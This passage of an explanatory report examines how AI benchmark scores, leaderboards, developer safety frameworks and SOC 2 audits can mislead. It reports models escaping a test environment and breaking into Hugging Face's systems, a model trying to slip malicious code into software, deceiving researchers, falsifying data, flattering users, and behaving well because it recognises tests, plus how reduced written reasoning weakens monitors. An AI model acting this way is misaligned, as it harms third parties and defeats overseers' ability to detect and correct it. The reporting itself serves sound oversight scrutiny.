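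When an outsider proposes a score, it appears with a "community" badge while the proposal is open, and the developer can remove it by closing the proposal. Developers need some such power, because otherwise a rival could fill their pages with false results, but they can also use it to remove a true result that embarrasses them. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* reports that the site keeps a history of changes to the results files, including who made them. A suspicious reader can search that history, though most people will probably look only at the page.

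The optional settings can change a score a lot. LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, has two published scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU, 63.7 and 48.8. *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, from the EvalEval Coalition, the group of researchers behind Evaluation Cards, attributes gaps like this to how each tester set up the evaluation. Both scores may be reported honestly, but a buyer who compares one model's score from a generous setup with another's from a strict one could easily pick the worse model.

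### Two meanings of "verified"

Hugging Face shows its "verified" badge when an entry contains a valid cryptographic token. The token, a form of attestation, shows that the test ran on Hugging Face's own computing service with Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. This makes it much harder to pass off a made-up score as real.

Evaluation Cards gives a "verified" checkmark to results that an organisation submits through its own Hugging Face account. EvalEval Coalition's *Get a verified checkmark* calls it a signal that "the numbers come straight from the source". The checkmark therefore concerns who sent the result, not how it was produced.

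| Case | "Verified" on Hugging Face | "Verified" on Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|
| A developer tests its model on its own computers and submits the score from its official account | No | Yes |
| A student tests the model on Hugging Face's service and submits the score from a personal account | Yes | No |
| A developer uses Hugging Face's service and its official account | Yes | Yes |
| A stranger copies a score from a paper | No | No |

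Hugging Face makes stronger claims for its badge elsewhere. In its launch announcement, it said that verified badges "prove that the results can be reproduced", and its *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* defines a verified result as "independently verified". The coalition's guide uses the same phrase for the badge. But the published condition does not require anyone other than the developer to start the test. A recorded run on a shared service makes the test much easier for someone else to repeat, but it doesn't mean that anyone has.

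The checkmark on Evaluation Cards helps guard against forged or misquoted numbers, and a note that opens beside the badge describes it accurately. The checkmark does not protect against a developer's own mistakes. The published conditions for both badges also don't cover how many times the developer ran the test before submitting a score, so a developer could run it ten times and submit the best result with either badge, or both.

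Neither badge requires a minimum score. A model that fails most of a safety test can carry both, because "verified" describes the score, not the model. Readers may miss this distinction. In the experiment by Powers and colleagues, people favoured a verified social media account about equally whether the platform checked identity documents or sold the badge. Labels such as "ran on Hugging Face" and "submitted by the organisation" would be harder to misread than "verified".

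### Missing settings and disagreeing scores

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, used the site to audit how people report AI test results. As of June 2026, their collection held 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

| Measure | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing settings | Combinations of model, benchmark and metric that lacked at least one basic setting | 48,698 of 50,461 (96.5%) |
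| Single reporter | Pairs of model and benchmark with results from only one party | 98.2% of 49,865 |
| Disagreement | Groups with the same model, benchmark and metric where organisations' scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's scale | 94 of 181 (51.9%) |
| Documentation | Share of 28 descriptive fields filled in for each benchmark | Median of 10.7% |

For most tests, the basic settings were temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, and maximum output length, which can cut a model off before it reaches an answer if set too low. Tests of AI agents also needed details such as the evaluation plan and limits, and every agent test in the collection lacked both.

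This is a modest standard, since an entry could meet it without giving the hardware or the random seed, which someone might need to repeat a test exactly. But the researchers gathered many results automatically from leaderboards and testing software, so they may have missed settings that a developer published in a technical report. That could partly explain why, where both a developer and an outsider had reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, compared with 16.6 per cent for the outsiders'.

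Poor reporting also occurs without automatic collection. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined academic papers that evaluate language models. Of the full papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, 21.2 per cent disclosed whether it was on. Only 18.4 per cent of full papers gave the date of the evaluation, although developers often update or replace models within months.

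The documentation figure is weaker evidence. Reuel and colleagues took most descriptive fields from automatically generated benchmark cards, but they had matching cards for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the median benchmark had no card. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with cards averaged 93 per cent and the rest 11 per cent. The median of 10.7 per cent may therefore mainly reflect that the project had not yet made cards for two-thirds of its benchmarks.

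When only one party reports a score, that party may be an outsider rather than the developer. Of GPT-5's 213 results, 186 came from outsiders. Scores reported only by the developer were most common for agent benchmarks, at 15.1 per cent, and rare for safety benchmarks, at 0.8 per cent. This is better than the 98.2 per cent figure might suggest, but a lone outsider can also make mistakes, and there is no second score to check the first against. The collection also can't include safety tests that developers keep private.

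The 51.9 per cent figure covers only 181 groups, so it does not mean that half of all published scores are unreliable. Reuel and colleagues found a disagreement above the threshold in 7.2 per cent of the about 900 pairs of model and benchmark that had more than one reporter. This share is much lower because most of those pairs evidently had no scores on the same metric to compare. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, 166 models had results from at least two organisations, and the site flagged six for disagreement.

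Some of the disagreements are large enough to affect a purchase. GPT-5's reported scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7 to 98.9 per cent. Other disagreements may be due to chance, because the 5 per cent threshold ignores random variation. On a 30-question test, a difference of two answers exceeds it. Benchmark articles often don't address this variation. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 such articles, in which 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

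### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Complete settings and several reporters would still not reveal scores that a developer chose not to publish. The best-known dispute over this concerns Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates the strength of competitors from the results of their contests. If two models have scores *A* and *B*, the chance that the first wins a vote is roughly

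1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of votes, and a lead of 17 points about 52 per cent.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that developers could test several unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and keep the results private. Between January and March 2025, the researchers identified 27 private versions from Meta, tested shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta's total was 43 when they included the site's separate leaderboard for models that handle images. They found no private tests by academic laboratories.

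Each score is partly luck, because it depends on which visitors vote and what they ask. The highest of several scores is therefore likely to overstate how good that model is. To measure the effect on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model from Cohere, without telling the operator they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

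The paper also reports a simulation of the gain from choosing the best of many versions, but its figures are inconsistent. The summary puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 versions, while the fuller description puts it at about 50 points for 20.

Arena replied that the claimed 100-point gain came from a simulation in which the researchers had arbitrarily chosen how much the versions' scores would vary. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and argued that even this would disappear as new visitors voted after release. It also noted that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap between them was statistical noise.

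Arena was right about the noise, but a developer who can pick the higher score benefits from it. Each copy's score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If the errors were independent, a developer who submitted two identical models and kept the better score would gain about 6 points on average, and one who submitted 27 would gain a little over 20. New votes would gradually remove that advantage, as Arena argued, but the developer may already have announced its leaderboard position by then.

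Part of the gain can also be real. If 27 versions differ, the winner is probably one of the better ones, and Arena thinks helping developers find it is a good use of the site. Developers who can afford many versions still have an advantage, and the winner may suit Arena's voters better than it suits other users. In one experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Arena objected that this is weak evidence of how people vote on the live site, because ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge.

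Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product. The two sides disagreed about the rules as well as the numbers. Singh and colleagues called private testing an unstated policy for preferred companies. Arena pointed to a policy it had published in March 2024 and said any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for.

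Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's rules as of April 2026, follows some of them:

| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Arena gives private scores only to the developer |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Several versions allowed, with no published number |
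| Retire equal shares of commercial and open models | No such rule |
| Show visitors the models whose scores are least certain | Usually equal chances, with more exposure for new and leading models |
| List every retired model | A public list |

The list of retired models was a clear improvement. The paper had found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in contests, though the site officially listed only 47 as retired.

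Arena also went beyond one of its promises. In 2025 it offered to mark a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel. Its 2026 rules mark the score of any model tested privately before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. The new votes correct for most of the luck in the original score, but the label doesn't reveal how many versions the developer tried.

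The rules are much stricter for models that the public can already use. Once Arena starts testing such a model, it will not pause or stop the test, and it publishes the score at the end. A developer that wants an early listing for an unreleased model must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. These rules bind a developer before it knows the result. Applying the rule on completing tests and publishing scores to private versions would answer the paper's main complaint, but developers might then do their early testing somewhere less visible.

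### What a safety score measures

A safety score can measure something other than safety, even if it is complete, reproducible and honestly chosen. Ren and colleagues tested this in 2024 by checking whether models that scored well on safety benchmarks were simply the more capable ones.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading. They put each test on the same scale and used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of tests along which the models differ most. If *B* is the table of rescaled scores and *w* contains the weight of each test, the capability score of model *i* is

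Bᵢ₁w₁ + Bᵢ₂w₂ + … + Bᵢ₁₂w₁₂

This one number captured 70.8 per cent of the variation in the models' results. The researchers then compared the ranking by capability with the ranking on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation:

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1. If five models have the same order on both lists except that two neighbours have swapped places, the result is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

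| Benchmark | What developers or researchers used it to study | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Supervising AI on tasks that are hard for people to check | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions about people | 0.33 |
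| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Social bias | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |

The tests of general ability had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other, so the first four benchmarks correlated with capability at least as strongly as ordinary capability tests did with one another. A developer could have trained a larger model and presented the resulting rise in its TruthfulQA score as the result of safety work. Higher scores always meant safer behaviour in this analysis, so the negative figure for sycophancy means that more capable models were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear.

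A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, because a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users, whatever the reason. But Ren and colleagues wanted to know whether a score measures progress on safety beyond what comes from building a more capable model, and a high correlation is a serious problem for that purpose. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, as they acknowledged, because a test that measured nothing would also have one.

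The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of test. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across language models, while another, root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20. A developer who compared two models by Brier score could easily mistake higher accuracy for better calibration.

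Warnings from a benchmark's creators may not prevent misuse. BBQ tests for bias with ambiguous questions and includes, for comparison, questions whose text gives the answer. Scores on these easier questions had a correlation of 0.77 with capability. Ren and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind for nevertheless presenting these scores as a safety metric.

The models in the study, such as Llama 2 and Mixtral, are now far behind the best, and the correlations may have changed. But the method takes few resources to repeat. Ren and colleagues recommended that creators of new safety benchmarks publish the correlation with capability, and a model card could show that correlation beside the score.

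A model can also score well on a safety test by recognising openly alarming words. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that widely used safety datasets rely heavily on such words and contain many near-duplicate items.

Ulurmak and Kurban reviewed 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety and concluded that safety scores can improve while the safety they are meant to measure remains uncertain. They found no broad safety protocol that developers applied consistently to the leading models. Organisations differ in the attacks they try, the number of attempts they allow and the judges they use, so two models with the same safety score may have faced very different tests. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting capability, behaviour under attack and the developer's disclosures separately instead of as one safety score.

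## Whether safety evaluations stop a model release

Leading AI developers describe in advance how they will respond to bad safety results, in documents called safety frameworks. A framework lists the abilities that would make a model dangerous, the level at which each becomes a concern, the protections the model would then need, and the people who decide. The companies write these documents themselves and can change them.

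### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers very large-scale harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model reaches the Critical threshold for cyberattacks if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

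The process from test to release has four steps:

1. Staff run automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance which suggests that the model may have the dangerous ability.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for more evidence first.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff describe the planned safeguards and the group judges whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It then recommends release, further testing or stronger safeguards.
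4. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

A model at the High level generally needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too. An unfavourable verdict therefore places conditions on a release rather than forbidding it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a long form of model card, shows how test results lead to a rating. OpenAI gave Astra four tests of whether it could help a novice make a known biological weapon. These are the results of three:

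| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Correcting faulty laboratory protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63% | 90% |

Astra exceeded the threshold on three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers because a refusal is little evidence of what a model could do. On the last test in the table, this moved Astra from well below the threshold to well above it. The approach is cautious, but few people who see only the final rating will know how much it affected the results.

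### Where discretion enters

OpenAI chose the thresholds and the tests, and its advisory group makes what the framework calls a "holistic judgment" about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Such judgment can improve a decision. For example, Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had met some of those flaws in training. It built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra did well on that too, which is much better evidence that it can turn flaws into attacks.

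Safeguards leave more room for disagreement, because OpenAI promises to reduce risk "sufficiently" without giving a probability or a maximum failure rate. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, objects that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". In OpenAI's tests with disguised requests for help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but about one in twelve still got past it. Other software also screens requests, so the overall protection may be adequate, but the framework gives outsiders no figure to compare it with.

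OpenAI can also relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

It is simpler for a company to rewrite its framework. OpenAI removed persuasion from the abilities its framework tracks in the April 2025 version, arguing that persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm and that other policies covered it. A worrying result on a persuasion test therefore no longer triggers the framework's safeguards. In May 2026, OpenAI said the framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements, which the company could presumably drop without breaking the law.

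### The GPT-4o update

Ten days after publishing that version, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how this happened.

Before the release, the automated tests generally looked good, and the few users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the favourable results against the testers' unease, and it decided to release the update. Two days later, it was clear that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began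 restoring the previous version the next day, 28 April.

In a blog post on the case, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was giving automated tests and user trials more weight than the judgment of people who had tried the model, whose hands-on checks had found what the metrics missed. The user trial also had a weakness. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it trained the update on, and it used the same kind of ratings to judge trials, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well in them.

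The testers' warning did not stop the release. At the time, the tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests for deception and false statements more to track progress. After withdrawing the update, it promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block later launches, even if the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions. It did not say who could overrule such a block.

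### GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that during ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, its models had escaped from the test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI paused some of its research and, for two weeks, some of the reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on its newest models.

Astra was not involved in the break-in, but on 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI tightened security and paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing.

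The framework had no specific rule for "cannot rule out". It required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards. For a model that OpenAI forecast would become Critical, it required extra safeguards during development. OpenAI's response was closer to the milder rule, since work that met the new security requirements could continue. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but on 18 August it was still planning the update.

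OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the slowdown nonetheless brought "great cost and delays" to the company's research, with many Astra projects still on pause and its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covered. Under the new monitoring rules, the most serious alerts go to staff in safety, security and research. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, which does not happen automatically.

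OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra was indeed Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The company had restarted the large training run four days earlier. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, and at first restricted the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* had said in August that the timing of the release was unclear, so outsiders can't tell how long the warning delayed it.

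OpenAI also introduced what it calls a blocking alignment evaluation, a test of whether the model behaves as intended. The model must pass this test before staff can use it widely as a coding agent. This closes an important gap, because a model can do damage inside a company long before its public release. The system card's account of internal use includes no pass mark and no information on whether any version of Astra failed.

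Astra was also released despite a finding that its monitorability was substantially lower than Sol's. Monitorability is how well people or software can detect a model's misbehaviour, partly by reading the reasoning it writes out as it works. A monitor has less to read if the model can do more of its work without writing any reasoning, and the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra could solve much harder mathematics problems this way than Sol could. Astra's time horizon was about 31 minutes, compared with 4 for Sol, although some of the problems may have appeared in Astra's training data.

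OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) included the decline among the seven most important facts about the launch. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company would need to strengthen its monitoring, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. In several tests, monitors that could also see the model's actions did much better than monitors that saw only its reasoning.

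OpenAI went ahead because Astra had respected safety restrictions more often than Sol in its alignment tests. But several of those results depend on monitoring. In the largest comparison, software looked for misbehaviour partly in the model's written reasoning, which had become less revealing in Astra. A drop in detected misbehaviour could therefore partly reflect worse detection. OpenAI promised not to accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it did not publish the limit, so outsiders cannot tell whether the next model has crossed it.

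### What the alignment tests can support

The improvements that OpenAI reported were large:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a planted target outside its assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Serious misbehaviour flagged in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

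Based on such results, OpenAI called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Transformer, a publication about AI, called the claim irresponsible because the most important evidence for it was questionable.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of new AI models, accepted that Astra behaves better than Sol in everyday work but objected to drawing a broad conclusion about alignment from that. In several of the tests, the model faced an obvious temptation but would almost certainly be caught if it gave in. A model that behaves well only when it expects to be caught would pass these tests as easily as a trustworthy one. Mowshowitz also worried that training might have removed some kinds of misbehaviour without changing the motives behind them, and he found the sudden fall to zero on the planted target more alarming than a partial improvement would have been.

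By this last argument, any result could count against the developer, since a high rate of attacks would also have been alarming. Mowshowitz answered that a fall of about 50 to 75 per cent would have been good news. The figures for access restrictions and coding tasks fell by 70 and 53 per cent, so some of the results are encouraging even by that standard.

OpenAI's best reply is in its revisions to the system card, made six days after the release. It had built several of the tests, including the one on access restrictions, after it finished training Astra. It had not created training exercises to match the planted-target test, so Astra's restraint there probably carried over from other training. When OpenAI left out coding tasks where either model said it suspected it was being tested, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than the other model. OpenAI also concedes in the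 revised card that finding no failures in these tests does not establish that Astra would respect every restriction elsewhere.

That is a good defence of the claim that Astra broke fewer rules than Sol in these tests, but not of the claim that it is "the world's most aligned model". An outside test shows why this difference matters. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the exercise, for example by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. The institute cautioned that Astra often suspected the setting was simulated, and said it did not know how much this affected the results.

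In December 2026 the institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases, and a pass is weaker evidence when a model may be behaving well because it suspects a test. Suppose a badly aligned model misbehaves in half the situations that it believes are real and in none that it believes are tests. If it recognises 96 per cent of tests, it will pass

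1 − 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.98

or 98 per cent of them, almost as many as a model that never misbehaves. The pass ratio would be about 1.02, so a pass would tell the developer almost nothing. A model that suspects a test may still behave as it would anywhere else, so this is close to the worst case.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 51 per cent of samples at the highest reasoning setting. In one test, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, partly because it had only three days to test the model.

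### GPT-6.1 Astra

Alignment tests did stop a release less than four weeks after GPT-6 Astra came out. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarises that report and adds that people had expected a major improvement, especially in working without human help.

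This is the strongest evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release. The company gave up a product weeks from launch because of the kind of behaviour that it had promised, after the GPT-4o episode, to treat as launch-blocking. A developer that ran tests only for show would have had little reason to do this.

OpenAI probably lost less from the cancellation than it seems, though. It had released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and two more GPT-6 models the week before it cancelled, so its customers already had new products. It then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It would be a harder test if a model failed when the company badly needed it and a rival was about to release a better one. Outsiders also can't tell from OpenAI's phrase "the bar" how far below it the model fell or whether earlier models would have cleared it.

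### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their abilities outstripped its ability to control them. In February 2026 it removed its unilateral commitments to pause from its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Axios quotes the new policy's rationale that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

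The argument has some force, because a pause by one company doesn't stop its rivals, and if the most careful developer falls behind, it may lose influence over how others build and regulate AI. OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals rests on similar reasoning. But any developer can make the same argument, and if every company accepted it, none would stop first. The argument also applies most strongly when competition is fierce, which is when a promise to stop would matter most.

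Much depends on whether other companies would slow down if one paused. A little evidence from August 2026 was discouraging. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its work days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down. Anthropic may have been right about its safeguards, and OpenAI had just had a serious incident, so the episode doesn't show how either company would respond to a longer pause by a rival.

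In November 2026 critics called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" in a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety. They accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

Anthropic can still hold back an unsafe model after dropping the commitment, and it changed its policy openly, which is better than keeping a promise on paper that it no longer intended to honour. But its rule on pausing is now advisory, not binding. If a test shows that Anthropic's controls are inadequate for a model's abilities, the company's leaders will decide at the time what to do.

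### Whether the checks bind

| Case | Unfavourable result | What it changed | Who reported the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Testers felt that something was off | Nothing before release | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber ability | Some work paused, security tightened, access restricted | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Monitorability fell | Openly reported, but the release went ahead | OpenAI |
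| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Fell short in alignment tests | Planned release cancelled | OpenAI and the Wall Street Journal |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | None; the company changed the rule | A future failure no longer commits it to pause alone | Anthropic |

Bad results on OpenAI's safety tests have delayed training and cancelled a release, and the tests have become harder to ignore since GPT-4o. Some are now binding checks inside the company, at least by OpenAI's own description. In decisions about whether to release a model, the tests are closer to advisory, because leaders weigh the results against standards they wrote and can revise. OpenAI documents the advisory group's decisions and lets employees request a summary, but it doesn't promise to publish the name of anyone who overrules the group. The public can't look up who accepted Astra's lower monitorability, or whether anyone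 in the group objected.

Almost everything known about these decisions comes from the companies that made them. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo tested how Astra behaved, but neither confirmed which training runs OpenAI had stopped or why its leaders approved the release. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay Astra, which confirms only that OpenAI said it had such plans. Outside assessors embedded at the companies and the auditors promised under the White House Accord may be able to confirm more.

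OpenAI had reasons to be truthful. Its account of GPT-4o was embarrassing, and employees or journalists could have exposed a false story about Astra. But it also chose what to publish, and both it and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's record is better than these cases suggest if it quietly shelved other models, and worse if it released one over its own testers' objections without telling anyone.

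## Automated compliance tools and certificates

AI developers decide for themselves whether a bad safety result will delay a release. A company that wants to prove it protects its customers' data usually needs an outside auditor's signature, which should make an unfavourable result harder to ignore. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and software firms now offer to do most of the work before the auditor signs.

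### How a SOC 2 report should arise

American technology companies commonly show a SOC 2 report to business customers who ask about data security. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the standards, and state laws require a licensed accountant to carry out the examination. AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki explains in *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026) that the examination gives the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. It can cover any combination of security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and the integrity of data processing, so two companies can advertise a SOC 2 report after very different examinations.

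The company first lists its controls, the measures it takes to protect data. A payroll provider might write that it removes a departing employee's access within 24 hours. For a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the controls are well designed as of a single date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, typically 3 to 12 months.

Suppose 80 people leave the payroll provider during that period, and two of them keep their access for more than a week. The auditor asks for the list of leavers, picks 25 and looks up when each one lost access. If the sample includes either of the two, the auditor records an exception and decides whether it is serious enough to affect the opinion at the front of the report. The chance that the sample misses both is

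55/80 × 54/79 = 0.47

Software can do this part of the job much better. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026) describes tools that connect to a client's systems and pull the evidence into a dashboard, so the client doesn't have to send dozens of screenshots. Such a tool could compare all 80 leavers with the access records and raise an alarm the day after someone left. It would be less useful for deciding whether 24 hours is too long for an employee who can move money. Most companies that sell these tools are not accounting firms, so they can't give the opinion either.

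An auditor can issue a report that lists exceptions or even gives an adverse opinion, so having a report doesn't mean a company did well. Pawlicki stresses that SOC 2 is not a certification, and objects to putting the same badge on every company that has had an examination. Customers have to read the report to find out what the auditor concluded.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar audits. In July 2025, Insight Partners led a $32 million investment in the company. Insight Partners' *Behind the Investment* said that work that traditionally took three months would take three weeks, "with minimal human lift", and described start-ups thanking Delve on LinkedIn when they announced their SOC 2 "certification".

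In March 2026 an anonymous writer who worked for one of Delve's customers accused the company of faking compliance. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) analysed 575 files linked from a leaked spreadsheet, of which 494 were draft SOC 2 reports and 81 concerned ISO 27001, an international security standard. One sentence about an "Endpoint Security Solution" appeared in 493 of the 494 drafts, as did a nonsensical sentence about cloud infrastructure. Both were in the section where a company is supposed to describe its own systems.

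Shared sentences are fairly weak evidence, since many small software companies protect their data in much the same way. The test results are more damaging. According to DeepDelver, the tests and conclusions were identical in all 259 Type II drafts. Every draft stated, for example, that the auditor could not test how the company communicates significant changes in key staff, because there had been none. Even if each company had a 99 per cent chance of getting through the period without such a change, the chance that all 259 did so would be

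0.99²⁵⁹ = 0.07

Start-ups change staff far more often than that, so the text almost certainly came from a template. All 259 drafts said that the auditor could not test the requirement to hold cybersecurity insurance because there had been no cyber incidents, which has no bearing on whether a company is insured.

| Part of a SOC 2 report | Who should write it | What DeepDelver reports about the drafts |
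|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Auditor | Same conclusion in each, with an audit firm's licence number already inserted |
| Management's statement that the report is accurate | Company | Company adds a signature |
| Description of the systems | Company | Template, plus a few paragraphs, a network diagram and an organisation chart |
| List of controls | Company, often with an adviser | Template |
| Tests and results | Auditor | Already filled in, and identical |

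Some of the drafts already contained the auditor's opinion and test results, even though the customers had not yet supplied their signature, description or diagram. DeepDelver concludes that Delve wrote them before any auditor saw the evidence. The blank fields don't quite prove this, because customers submit most of their evidence elsewhere on the platform and may have done so before completing the draft.

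DeepDelver also describes using the product, which offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never happened and three security incidents for a simulation. Delve marked some employees as having passed the required training and device checks when they had done none of them. The customer could also publish a "trust page", a public list of its security measures, before doing any work. The page listed a penetration test (a simulated attack by hired experts) and trial recoveries of lost data, though neither had taken place, and the list was the same after the audit. If this account is accurate, the trust page was a decorative check, because it would have been the same whatever the customer did.

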